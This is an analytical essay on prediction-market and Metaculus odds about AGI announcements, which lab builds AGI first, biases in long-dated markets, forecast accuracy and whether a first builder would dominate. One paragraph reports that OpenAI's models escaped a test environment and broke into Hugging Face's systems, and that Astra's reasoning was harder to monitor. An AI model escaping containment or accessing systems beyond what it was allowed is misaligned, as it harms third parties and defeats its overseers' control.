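| Chance of an announcement | Date of price | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Polymarket) | 3 June 2026 | 12% | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI (Kalshi) | April 2026 | 15% | 26% | — | 44% | — |
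| Any company (Kalshi) | June 2026 | — | — | 64% | 71% | 73% |

The odds that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026 hardly moved for half a year. In late 2025, they were 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket, according to The Information. If the chance per month had stayed the same, a price of 13% in mid-December should have fallen to about 7.5% by early June, with seven months left in the year. Polymarket's price was still 12% in early June, which implies that traders had come to see an announcement in any given month as roughly 60% more likely than before.

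### Who would announce first?

Kalshi's two contracts together put a ceiling on the chance that OpenAI will announce first. OpenAI can't be the first to announce before 2030 unless it announces before 2030, so

P(OpenAI first, given that somebody announces) ≤ P(OpenAI announces) / P(somebody announces) = 44 / 71 = 62%.

The 44% includes cases in which OpenAI announces after somebody else, so the chance would equal 62% only if OpenAI were first in every case where it announced.

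The ceiling is uncertain because the 44% is from April and the 71% is from June. The any-company price was only 57% in late March, and using that figure instead raises the ceiling to 77%. The calculation also assumes that any statement that satisfies the OpenAI contract would satisfy the stricter any-company contract. A vaguely worded announcement might satisfy only the OpenAI contract, in which case the 44% is too high for this calculation.

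The real chance is below 62%, by an amount that depends on how likely it is that OpenAI and another company both announce AGI before 2030. The table below assumes that if both do, each is equally likely to go first.

| Assumption | Another company announces | Both announce | OpenAI first, if anybody announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and others never both announce | 27% | 0% | 62% |
| The announcements are independent | 48% | 21% | 47% |
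| OpenAI announces only if another company does too | 71% | 44% | 31% |

In June, Metaculus forecasters gave OpenAI a 21.6% chance of building AGI first, well below the lowest of these figures. For the Kalshi prices to match 21.6%, OpenAI would have to be first in only about 35% of the cases where it announces AGI.

The different deadlines explain a little of the gap. Kalshi's contracts cover announcements before 2030, while the Metaculus question runs until the end of 2075, and today's leaders are more likely to be first if AGI comes early. But even if only Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI could build AGI before 2030, and their relative odds stayed the same, OpenAI's chance would rise only to 27% (21.6 / 81.1).

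OpenAI's readiness to announce may explain more. To get from 27% to the 47% in the middle row, OpenAI would have to be about two and a half times as ready as its rivals to claim AGI. That is plausible for a company whose charter makes AGI its goal. But Manifold's traders gave xAI the same 14% chance as OpenAI of claiming AGI before 2027.

Some of the gap may be noise. Polymarket's contract had attracted only 504 traders and $78,000 of trading by June. Kalshi's any-company prices implied a 19% chance of an AGI announcement during 2029 if no company had made one before then. The equivalent chance for 2030 was 7%. There is no obvious reason for an announcement to become so much less likely in 2030, so at least one of these prices is probably off by a few points.

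None of these prices measures the chance that AGI will exist, because a company can announce AGI without having it or have it without announcing it:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Suppose OpenAI has a 50% chance of building AGI before 2030, an 80% chance of announcing it if it does, and an 8% chance of claiming it if it doesn't. The contract should then cost 44 cents (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 8). It should also cost 44 cents if OpenAI has only a 25% chance of building AGI but a 32% chance of claiming it if it doesn't (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 32).

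### September 2026

OpenAI's leaders were discussing AGI well before the September launch. In July, chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, then the company's newest model, was near the threshold, according to 龙's article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Around the start of September, Altman took a different position on a podcast, calling AGI "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term". These quotations warrant some caution because they come from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a personal blog by an account named "hermes-bot".

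OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited group of organisations. Its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack, a technology news site. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman didn't say yes or no. He said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

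Brockman's plainest remark was "For me personally, I do think we're there." Reports differ on where he said it. NDTV, citing The Verge, includes it in the launch coverage, while AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) attributes it to an interview with the newsletter Stratechery. He more likely said it at the launch briefing, because Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) included the words "we're there" on the evening of 3 September, the day before Stratechery published its interview.

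Brockman was a little vaguer in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), recorded before the launch. He said that most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere around the model before Astra, Astra itself or the model after it, and that in a sense the AGI era had already begun. This account comes from a Chinese summary by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*.

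By 10 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had gone further and said "AGI has arrived." AGI Society pointed out that neither he nor Brockman defined AGI or named a test that Astra had passed.

### Did OpenAI itself make the claim?

Reporters who covered the launch disagreed about whether OpenAI had claimed AGI. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but was leaving users to decide about Astra, though the headline attributes his closing words to the company. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI considered Astra the likely onset of AGI, while Android Authority reported that OpenAI "isn't officially calling Astra AGI". In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributed the claim to "OpenAI representatives".

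The company's own release supports Android Authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world, but outside the footnotes it uses the letters "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3. The release would have been the obvious place for OpenAI to announce AGI.

Here is how the three contracts seem to apply to the statements:

| Statement | OpenAI (Polymarket) | OpenAI (Kalshi) | Any company (Kalshi) |
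|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Open to dispute | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| Huang: "AGI has arrived" | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Polymarket's contract is the hardest to judge. Brockman was surely an official representative, since he is the company's president and was speaking at its own press briefing, so the argument would be about whether he announced anything. His phrase "for me personally" suggests an opinion, and he didn't make a formal declaration when directly invited to. A trader holding YES shares could reply that the rule requires an official speaker, not a formal statement.

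The same trader could cite headlines as the "consensus of credible reporting", including Fried's and that of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. But Constantin's headline attributes the claim to Brockman rather than the company, and Android Authority's report contradicts the idea that OpenAI made an official claim, so it would be an exaggeration to call this a consensus. Altman is also an official representative, and it would be strange for a company to announce that it had created something its chief executive had just called irrelevant. NO is the better reading, although UMA's token holders could still vote the other way.

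YES is harder to argue for under Kalshi's contract on OpenAI, because press reports don't count as verification and the release contains no claim of AGI. The best remaining argument is that Brockman's words came from OpenAI because he spoke at an OpenAI briefing, but this again depends on whether a personal opinion counts as an announcement.

Fried's summary alone would almost be enough for the contract on any company to pay out. Axios, which published it, is one of Kalshi's listed sources, and Fried used "reached", one of the four verbs accepted under the rule. However, the rule requires an official announcement, and Brockman did not explicitly say in any of his quoted remarks that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

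Huang made the least hedged statement, but he didn't name a company that had achieved AGI, and Nvidia didn't claim to have built it.

### How the platforms responded

No prices for the three contracts are available from September 2026 or later, nor is any record of a dispute, clarification or payout. OpenAI could still make a clearer announcement before the contracts end, since Polymarket's runs until 31 December 2026 and Kalshi's run for years longer.

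From September onwards, the Polymarket contract could pay out if the judges accepted Brockman's remarks or if a clearer announcement came before the deadline. Suppose a trader saw a 25% chance that the judges would accept the remarks and, if they didn't, a 5% chance of a clearer announcement. The fair price would be about 29 cents (25 + 0.75 × 5), and 25 cents of that would depend on how the judges interpreted something Brockman had already said. A jump in the price after the launch would therefore have been poor evidence that traders thought AGI had arrived.

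Metaculus forecasters clearly didn't believe the executives. In October, their median date for the first general AI system was still four years away. That date had moved much earlier since June, so Astra may well have impressed them, but other advances over the summer could also have caused the shift.

Manifold's first-builder market can resolve based on a consensus among AI researchers, but statements from two executives with products to sell don't amount to one. Live Science reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators questioned whether Astra's scores showed general intelligence.

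Astra's release probably did decide Manifold's market on which laboratory would first reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3, because that market depends on a test score. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. Either score is above 50%, so the market creator's unresolved question about outside software wouldn't change the winner. The highest rival score in OpenAI's comparison is 30.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although the comparison gives no score for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI was the traders' favourite in May, at 32%.

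ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a near-perfect score shouldn't be taken as proof of AGI.

### Reasons to claim AGI and reasons not to

The most obvious reason to claim AGI is money. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the Financial Times presented Astra as arriving ahead of a planned stock-market listing. It adds that cheaper Chinese models already figure in arguments about what OpenAI is worth. A company's valuation is easier to defend against cheaper competitors if the company has AGI, or if investors think it does. Huang also has a commercial interest. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, and believing that this produced AGI would encourage other companies to buy more.

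A company also has a commercial motive to talk about a product that customers can buy, even if it isn't the company's best system. Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had generated the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. AGI Society notes that abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to Astra. If one of OpenAI's models was the first AGI, it might not have been the one Brockman was launching.

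A formal claim to have built AGI would be easier to attack than a remark about an era. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and critics could quote the company's release against such a claim. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks, although these scores don't show that people would do better.

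OpenAI also had reasons to avoid alarming anyone. Siegler expected talk of AGI to feed a growing public backlash against AI. Astra was the first model OpenAI had classed as reaching its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and the company admitted that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A formal declaration of AGI would have given regulators another reason to step in.

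Declaring AGI was much more serious under the old AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because Microsoft's commercial rights depended on the declaration. Microsoft therefore had good reason to contest any claim, and OpenAI's executives had reason to choose their words carefully. Brockman's reply at the briefing confirms that the clause no longer applies.

The clause's removal probably makes casual claims of AGI more common, because they no longer threaten a partner's licence. It also removes one of OpenAI's main reasons to make a formal claim. Kalshi's contracts, especially the one covering any company, require something close to a formal claim, so the change could make a payout less likely.

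Prices give no sign that traders expected the end of the clause to have a large effect in either direction. Miller (2026), in *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*, reported the end of the clause on 27 April. Five weeks later, Polymarket traders put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 at 12%, within its late-2025 range.

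## How far can the numbers be trusted?

The odds can be wrong because forecasters misjudge the race. They can also stay wrong if traders who know better would earn too little by correcting them. This second problem is most likely on questions that take years to settle, and Manifold's market on who builds AGI first may not pay out until 2030.

### Why long shots stay overpriced

In November 2025, Manifold's traders gave governments a 9% chance of revealing AGI first. Suppose one trader is sure the right figure is 3%. NO shares cost 0.91 tokens each, and the trader thinks each has a 97% chance of paying one token. The expected gain is 0.97 / 0.91 − 1 = 6.6%, but over five years that is only about 1.3% a year. Even a trader who thought governments had no chance would expect to earn only 1.9% a year. Traders with a better use for their tokens won't make the bet that would lower the price, so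 a price of 9% doesn't mean that traders believe the chance is 9%.

More generally, take an answer with price q and true chance p that will settle in T years. A trader who wants a return of r a year bets against it only if

(1 − p) / (1 − q) > (1 + r)^T.

At 5% a year for five years, the right-hand side is 1.28. An answer with no chance of being correct could then be priced as high as 21.6% before this trader would bet against it.

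The price of an unlikely answer can stay too high. In 2022, a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten admitted to adding Elon Musk to a Manifold market on the US presidency as a joke, with a bet of 11 tokens (then worth 11 cents). Musk is ineligible because he wasn't born a US citizen, but his chance still stood at 5%. The commenter blamed the small amount of money in the market and the lack of a good way to bet against an answer.

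*No, the Polymarket price does not mean we can immediately*, a post on the website LessWrong, describes a bet that takes years to settle as a loan to the platform. People may refuse to bet against a 16% price because they don't want to make the loan, even if they think the true chance is lower. The post proposes no longer forcing the YES and NO prices to add up to a dollar, and reading the odds from their ratio instead. If traders believed the chance was 3% and wanted a return of 5% a year for five years, they would pay about 2.4 cents for YES and 76 cents for NO. The ratio of those prices gives the 3% chance the traders believed in.

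On a question with several answers, the percentages must total 100%, so if outsiders are priced too high, leaders are priced too low. A trader can then buy shares in a leader instead of betting against an outsider. If all six excess points in the government's price should have gone to OpenAI, its shares would cost 0.29 tokens and be worth 0.35, a gain of 21%, or 3.8% a year. But if the six points should have been split among the other seven answers in proportion to their prices, shares in each would gain only 6.6%, the same as the NO shares.

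Metaculus doesn't have this problem, because forecasters there can enter 3% without locking up any tokens. In November 2025, organisations outside the top three had 25.6% on Metaculus and 35.5% on Manifold. Manifold's figure was higher even though the Metaculus question gives outsiders decades longer to win, which is consistent with long shots being overpriced on Manifold. But the two questions also differ in wording and in who answers them, so locked-up tokens may explain only part of the gap.

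### Do Manifold's loans solve the problem?

Manifold's remedy is to lend traders the tokens they have staked. Each day, a trader can borrow 1% of whatever remains tied up, interest-free, and repay it when the bet settles. A trader who borrows every day has half the stake back after 69 days and 97% after a year.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that the loans barely reduce what traders lose by waiting for a bet to settle. Its example is a 100-token bet on a fair coin flip that settles in a week, made by a trader who discounts future winnings by 1% a day. The bet is worth −6.8 tokens without loans and −6.6 with them. If Manifold instead paid interest of 1% a day on the stake, the bet would be worth −0.07 tokens.

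However, a week is too short to show how much loans help with a long-dated bet. Suppose a trader discounts the future at 5% a year and makes a fair 100-token bet that settles in five years. The delay costs this trader 21.6 tokens without loans but only 1.3 with them, because the loans return nearly the whole stake in the first year. For the bet against a government, 100 NO shares would be worth −15 tokens without loans and +3.5 with them. Daily loans would therefore remove most of the bias, as long as traders could always get them.

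Traders can't always get loans. Manifold used to lend 4% a day and later 1.5%, according to a comment on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026). In January 2026, Manifold's *New financial system* restored daily loans but capped a user's total loans at their net worth, and loans on any one market at 5% of their net worth. Manifold expected to make further changes within a week, so the current terms may differ.

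Those limits matter most for heavy traders, who are the most likely to correct a wrong price. One, with loans of about 126,000 tokens against a net worth of 121,000, complained of having "no way to invest" in a three-year market where they saw a return of over 5%. Another argued that a limit on total loans pushes people towards short-term markets, where each token they borrow earns a profit sooner.

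Manifold also introduced margin loans, which users can take at any time at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year. Borrowing 91 tokens for five years to bet against a government would cost about 50 tokens in interest, even without compounding, for an expected gain of six. Manifold briefly paid 5% a year on open positions, which would have helped more, but stopped partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest.

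*Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it is plausible that loans keep long-term prices accurate, but that nobody has demonstrated it. Traders also don't have to wait until 2030, since they can sell as soon as the price moves their way. If the government's price fell to 3% within a year, traders betting against it would earn the whole 6.6% in that year. But other traders would have to push the price down, and they face the same poor return.

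### Winnings that arrive after AGI

AGI could make winnings worth less, either by making everybody rich or by killing the winners. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* gives markets on human extinction as an example of visible failure, since nobody would be alive to collect.

If traders expect money to be worth less to them after AGI, that pushes down the price of a contract on whether AGI will arrive. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline, and values a dollar received after AGI at half a dollar today. YES pays a dollar only if AGI arrives, so the trader will pay at most 25 cents for it (0.5 × 0.5).

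A question about who builds AGI is less vulnerable to the possibility that money loses value after AGI, because every answer pays out after AGI. If winnings lose the same share of their value whichever organisation is first, the relative prices don't change, although traders have less reason to bet at all. The prices do change if the loss depends on which organisation is first. Suppose three laboratories are equally likely to be first, but traders expect winnings to be worth half as much if laboratory A is first, perhaps because they don't trust its safety work. The prices would be 20% for A and 40% for each of the others.

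If nobody has built AGI by 2030, Manifold's market pays out on whichever organisation is furthest ahead, so only part of the price depends on who builds AGI first. With a 44% chance of AGI by then, that part should normally be 44%. If traders value tokens half as much after AGI, it falls to 28%.

This objection is much weaker for play money than for cash. According to Manifold's documentation, users can't convert its tokens into cash, so the tokens have little economic value for AGI to destroy. One regular user described them as a way to track the quality of their own predictions. Metaculus forecasters compete for points, which are also worth about as much after AGI as before to anyone who still cares about them.

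### Few forecasters and very little money

The Metaculus question had 61 forecasters in November 2025 and 98 by October 2026. By comparison, 755 people forecast on Metaculus's question about the highest score reached before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test.

The site's weighting makes the group's effective size smaller still. A standard measure of this is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, 98 forecasters count for about as much as 34 equally weighted ones, and 61 for about as much as 25.

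The odds are noisy because they come from a small group of forecasters, 78 in June 2026. If they were a random sample of people who follow AI, and their individual forecasts for a laboratory had a standard deviation of 12 points, the median for one laboratory would have a standard error of nearly three points. The gap between two laboratories would have a standard error of at least four. Alphabet led Anthropic by 6.7 points, and Anthropic led OpenAI by 4.8. A different sample could quite easily have put OpenAI second, and might even have put Anthropic first.

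Manifold's market is thinner. By November 2025, its 60 traders had bet 4,670 tokens on *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, an average of 78 each. Five new users, with 1,000 free tokens each, could have bet more than all 60 combined. The bets were worth about $47 in total, at the rate of about 100 tokens to the dollar that one user quoted in January 2026.

Trading with real money doesn't guarantee stable prices either. In June 2026, the price of a Kalshi contract on any company announcing AGI before October fell by more than 50 percentage points in a week, so it must have started above 50%. Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2029 was only 64% that month. Together, these prices would imply that if a company announced AGI before 2029, it would probably do so before October 2026.

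If a probability is well calibrated and starts at p, the squares of its later changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question settles. This average is never more than 0.25, and a single fall of more than 50 percentage points exceeds that by itself. Dramatic news can occasionally justify such a fall, but it is more likely to come from a few orders in a nearly empty order book.

The evidence is mixed on how much the number of forecasters affects accuracy. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) states that markets become more accurate as more people bet, both in theory and in practice. But *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, which compares the two sites on matching questions, found no obvious tendency for Manifold to do better on questions with more forecasters. It cautions that the number of forecasters is a poor measure on Manifold,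 because one user willing to spend enough can set the price.

More forecasters would make the odds more accurate if they brought new information or corrected obvious mistakes. Another 500 people reading the same news would make the odds steadier, but they would know little more than the current forecasters about what the laboratories haven't released. Low participation is therefore a good reason to ignore differences of a few points, but not to think the odds are biased towards any particular laboratory.

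### Who takes part, and do insiders trade?

Forecasters who think alike can also make the same mistake, and adding more people like them doesn't correct it. The closest evidence on who answers questions like these comes from a survey on how AI would progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the participants as mostly junior people who expected AGI fairly soon and saw a high risk of catastrophe. The organisers recruited them mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI.

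These forecasters expected unusually fast progress in AI but still underestimated the combined revenue of companies building AGI by a factor of about two, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A similar mistake would matter for the odds on who builds AGI first, because revenue pays for computing power and some laboratories have grown much faster than others. The people forecasting those odds may be a different group, but they probably read many of the same sources.

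Staff at AI labs know things that other forecasters don't. In late 2025, The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop employees from using confidential information to place bets. Bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a single week.

Insider trading may be welcome to someone who only wants accurate odds. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that it hurts other traders but should make prices more accurate. That argument is right but incomplete, because traders who expect to lose to insiders may stop betting, which would make the market thinner.

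Insiders have little reason to bet on who will build AGI first. An OpenAI researcher may know that an unreleased model is remarkable, but would also need to know what Google and Anthropic have. A winning bet on Manifold would earn the researcher only tokens with no cash value, several years from now, whereas a contract on next month's model release could pay thousands of dollars almost at once. The first-builder odds therefore probably contain very little inside information, which makes them fairer to other traders but less accurate.

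Odds are also less trustworthy when bettors can influence the result. A market on who would become an administrator of Astral Codex Ten's chat server was once the largest on its platform, and several of the people making the choice admitted they had bet on it. An executive with a bet on the AGI race could decide to announce AGI, though nobody could make a laboratory win the race just to collect on a bet.

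### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecast scores 0, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25.

*Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* found that the Metaculus Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, compared with 0.33 for random guesses. It also found that there were too few questions to tell whether the forecasts were calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance, for example, happen about 30% of the time.

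*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* reports almost the same score, 0.2027. Perfectly calibrated forecasters giving the same probabilities as the Metaculus users would have expected 0.2032, so the users seem to have judged their own uncertainty very well, though they didn't know a great deal. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave either 72% or 28% on every question would get about the same score.

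Accuracy falls quickly as the time to the result increases. In an older set of resolved AI questions, the Metaculus community's average score (lower is better) was 0.205 a month before the result, 0.240 six months before and 0.254 a year before, which is slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Across all subjects, the one-year average was 0.145. But the set contained only 13 AI questions with forecasts made a year before the result, and only one with a forecast made three years before. Long-running questions tend to be about less likely events, which makes a good score easier to achieve, so the figures across all subjects may look better than they should.

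Metaculus itself warns that a good record on its other AI questions might not be enough to make forecasts about AGI reliable. Forecasters need to understand things like access to hardware to predict AGI, but they could understand all of them and still be wrong.

These scores also come from yes-or-no questions, while the first-builder question has six options. Metaculus has offered multiple-choice questions only since about the end of 2023, so none could have run for five years before settling. Better tools won't fill that gap soon, because they can only score questions with known results. The developer wasabipesto's site Brier.fyi, which compares the accuracy of Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, has this limit.

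### Two settled questions about which organisation would win

A few short questions have had the same form as the first-builder question, including Good Judgment Open's question on the 2025 ARC Prize. It resolved to "Another organization", which forecasters had given a 28% chance, just behind OpenAI's 29%.

When a question has several options, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors on all of them. The winner contributes (1 − 0.28)² = 0.52, and the six losing companies contribute 0.13 between them, for a total of 0.65. Giving each of the seven options an equal chance would have scored 0.86, so the forecast was clearly better than an uninformed guess.

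The forecast was also lucky. If its own odds were right, its expected score was about 0.79. It would have beaten equal odds only if OpenAI or "Another organization" won, and it gave those outcomes a combined chance of about 56%. It would have scored 0.87 if Google won, slightly worse than equal odds, and 1.03 if Anthropic won.

The forecasters probably made a mistake, too. They gave about 72% to six large developers in a contest with strict limits on computing power, leaving about 28% for "Another organization". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists large commercial models separately and describes the contest entries as efficient methods built specifically for the prize. The contest drew 1,455 teams, and the winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. Careful readers of the rules would have put "Another organization" well above 28%. The question had only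 23 forecasters, while Good Judgment Open questions average 136 in their first six months, so perhaps few people looked closely.

The other question is Manifold's four-option market on which laboratory would first reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI was the favourite in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on the standard version in September should have decided the market in OpenAI's favour, although no record of the payout is available. Astra also passed 50% at the next two lower reasoning settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A trader might dispute the result because a note on the official leaderboard limits it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000. But ARC Prize verified the score and has promised to put both versions of the results on the leaderboard, so the cost limit shouldn't change the winner.

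| | ARC Prize 2025 | First to 50% on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters or traders | 23 | 22 |
| Date of the odds | November 2025 (final) | May 2026 |
| Favourite | OpenAI, 29% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Winner | "Another organization", 28% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Brier score | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Brier score for equal odds | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The favourite lost once and won once, which is about as well as one could expect favourites at around 30% to do. Both forecasts beat equal odds, but that is a low standard, because anyone who read AI news in May 2026 could have guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would probably be first to 50%.

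The difference in computing power is more informative. Outsiders won the contest that limited it, while one of the richest laboratories won ARC-AGI-3, where it could spend freely. One trader on the Manifold market had expected the opposite, arguing that a group outside the current approach was more likely to find a clean solution. Nobody limits how much computing power a company can use to build AGI, so the ARC-AGI-3 result is the better guide, and it gives some support to the low odds for outsiders on Metaculus.

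Traders were less successful at predicting how far the winner would get. In spring 2026, traders on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a reasonable 52% chance that a model would reach that score before 2027. In May, the 75 traders on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* gave only a 16% chance that a model would match or beat the human baseline by the end of the year, and one commenter put the chance below 1%. Four months later, Astra scored 99.9% using software that preserved its reasoning between steps. With the same software and its highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

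That mistake matters for questions that cover longer periods, because an outsider's chance of building AGI first depends heavily on how much time is left to catch up. A forecaster who knows which laboratory is ahead today could still give outsiders the wrong odds by misjudging the pace of progress.

Short questions can test whether forecasters read the rules and know who the leaders are, but not whether they can predict new laboratories, mergers or changes of method over a decade, because very little of that happens in four months. Two results are also far too few. It would take about 130 questions to tell whether favourites at 33% win a third of the time rather than a quarter. The most useful questions would run for several years and set no limit on computing power, but traders have the least reason to correct a bad price on those.

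## Would the first builder dominate?

Alphabet's 33% on Metaculus is its estimated chance of building AGI first, not a forecast of its share of whatever power AGI brings.

The odds on who builds AGI first don't measure whether the first builder would dominate. Suppose forecasters give Alphabet 33%, Anthropic 26%, OpenAI 22% and everyone else 19%. The first AGI might improve itself so quickly that no rival ever catches up, or rivals might build their own within weeks and several organisations might go on competing much as they do now. Even forecasters who knew which would happen might publish the same odds, because they would be just as unsure who will finish first.

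Even the average outcome can be the same. Alphabet's expected share is 33% in both worlds if it has a 33% chance of getting everything in the first and is certain to get 33% in the second.

A clear leader can also fail to dominate. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped an index of AI capabilities for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI* that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 174 points by November 2026.

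Formal models of the race separate who builds AGI first from how much the first builder gains. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first player to deploy a safe AGI receives (1 − S) of its value, where S is the second player's market share. According to the paper, S should be close to zero if the winner takes all. If rivals followed within weeks, S could be nearly half. The two players start out identical, so neither is the favourite whatever the value of S.

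### Combining the two chances

The chance that some organisation builds AGI first and then dominates is a sum over all the organisations:

P(first builder dominates) = sum of P(organisation is first) × P(it dominates, given that it is first)

The first-builder odds supply only the first factor. The table combines them with two invented sets of values for the second.

| | Chance of being first | Chance of dominating if first (equal) | Product | Chance of dominating if first (unequal) | Product |
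|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 33% | 10% | 3.3% | 20% | 6.6% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 10% | 2.6% | 5% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI | 22% | 10% | 2.2% | 10% | 2.2% |
| Everyone else | 19% | 10% | 1.9% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.0% | | 12.0% |

The total is 10% whoever leads the race if every organisation has the same chance of dominating. When those chances differ, who leads matters only slightly. If Alphabet and Anthropic swapped their chances of being first, the total would fall from 12% to about 11%. Moving some probability of being first from one organisation to another changes the total by the amount moved times the difference between their chances of dominating. Doubling every chance of dominating would raise the total to 24%, so somebody worried about dominance should spend more time on those chances than on who is ahead.

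The second factor also affects which organisation is likely to dominate. In the unequal case, Alphabet accounts for 6.6 of the 12 points, so if the first builder does dominate, there is a 55% chance that it is Alphabet, although Alphabet has only a 33% chance of being first.

### What forecasters expect after AGI

Three Metaculus questions and one Manifold question are relevant to the second factor. Two of the Metaculus questions belong to *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series about how power and wealth might be distributed by then.

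| Question | January–April 2025 | November–December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a single AI company dominate the world economy five years after AGI? (Metaculus) | 7%, range 2–16% (54 people) | 6% (70) | 5% (78) |
| Will an AI company be a military power five years after AGI? (Metaculus) | 10%, range 5–26% (55) | 6% (59) | 5% (65) |
| Will transformative AI result in a singleton, as opposed to a multipolar world? (Metaculus) | 50%, range 17–74% (54) | 33% (59) | — |
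| Will one superintelligence be alone long enough to become more powerful than any single government? (Manifold) | 64% (18) | 64% (18) | — |

The wording of the military question comes from *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024). Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) uses "singleton" to mean a single power in control of the world, whereas a multipolar world has several competing powers.

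The economy question covers any AI company, whether or not it was first, so its 5% is an upper limit on the chance that a company builds AGI first and dominates the economy five years later. The chance that a company is first is 87%, so a company that builds AGI first has, very roughly, at most a 6% chance of dominating (5 / 87).

One group of Metaculus users gave 5% and another gave 50%, and later 33%, but the questions differ enough that both answers could be reasonable.

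A singleton could be a company, a government, an alliance of governments or an AI system that nobody controls. A forecast of 33% for a singleton can therefore be consistent with a very low one for corporate dominance. In an invented example, a forecaster could reach 33% by giving 3% to a company within five years, 5% to a company later, 10% to governments and 15% to an AI system.

The deadlines are also far apart. A singleton has until 2050 to emerge. The company questions concern the situation five years after AGI but are due to end on 1 January 2036, so the full five years can pass in time only if AGI arrives before 2031.

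Dominating the economy that quickly would take extraordinary growth. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion, and the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. If "dominate" meant half of world output and the five years began today, Anthropic would have to multiply its revenue by about 3.6 every year. A power could control the world's governments with a much smaller share of the economy. Metaculus forecasters don't expect explosive growth in the world economy. In October 2026, the median forecast from 35 people was that it would be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI.

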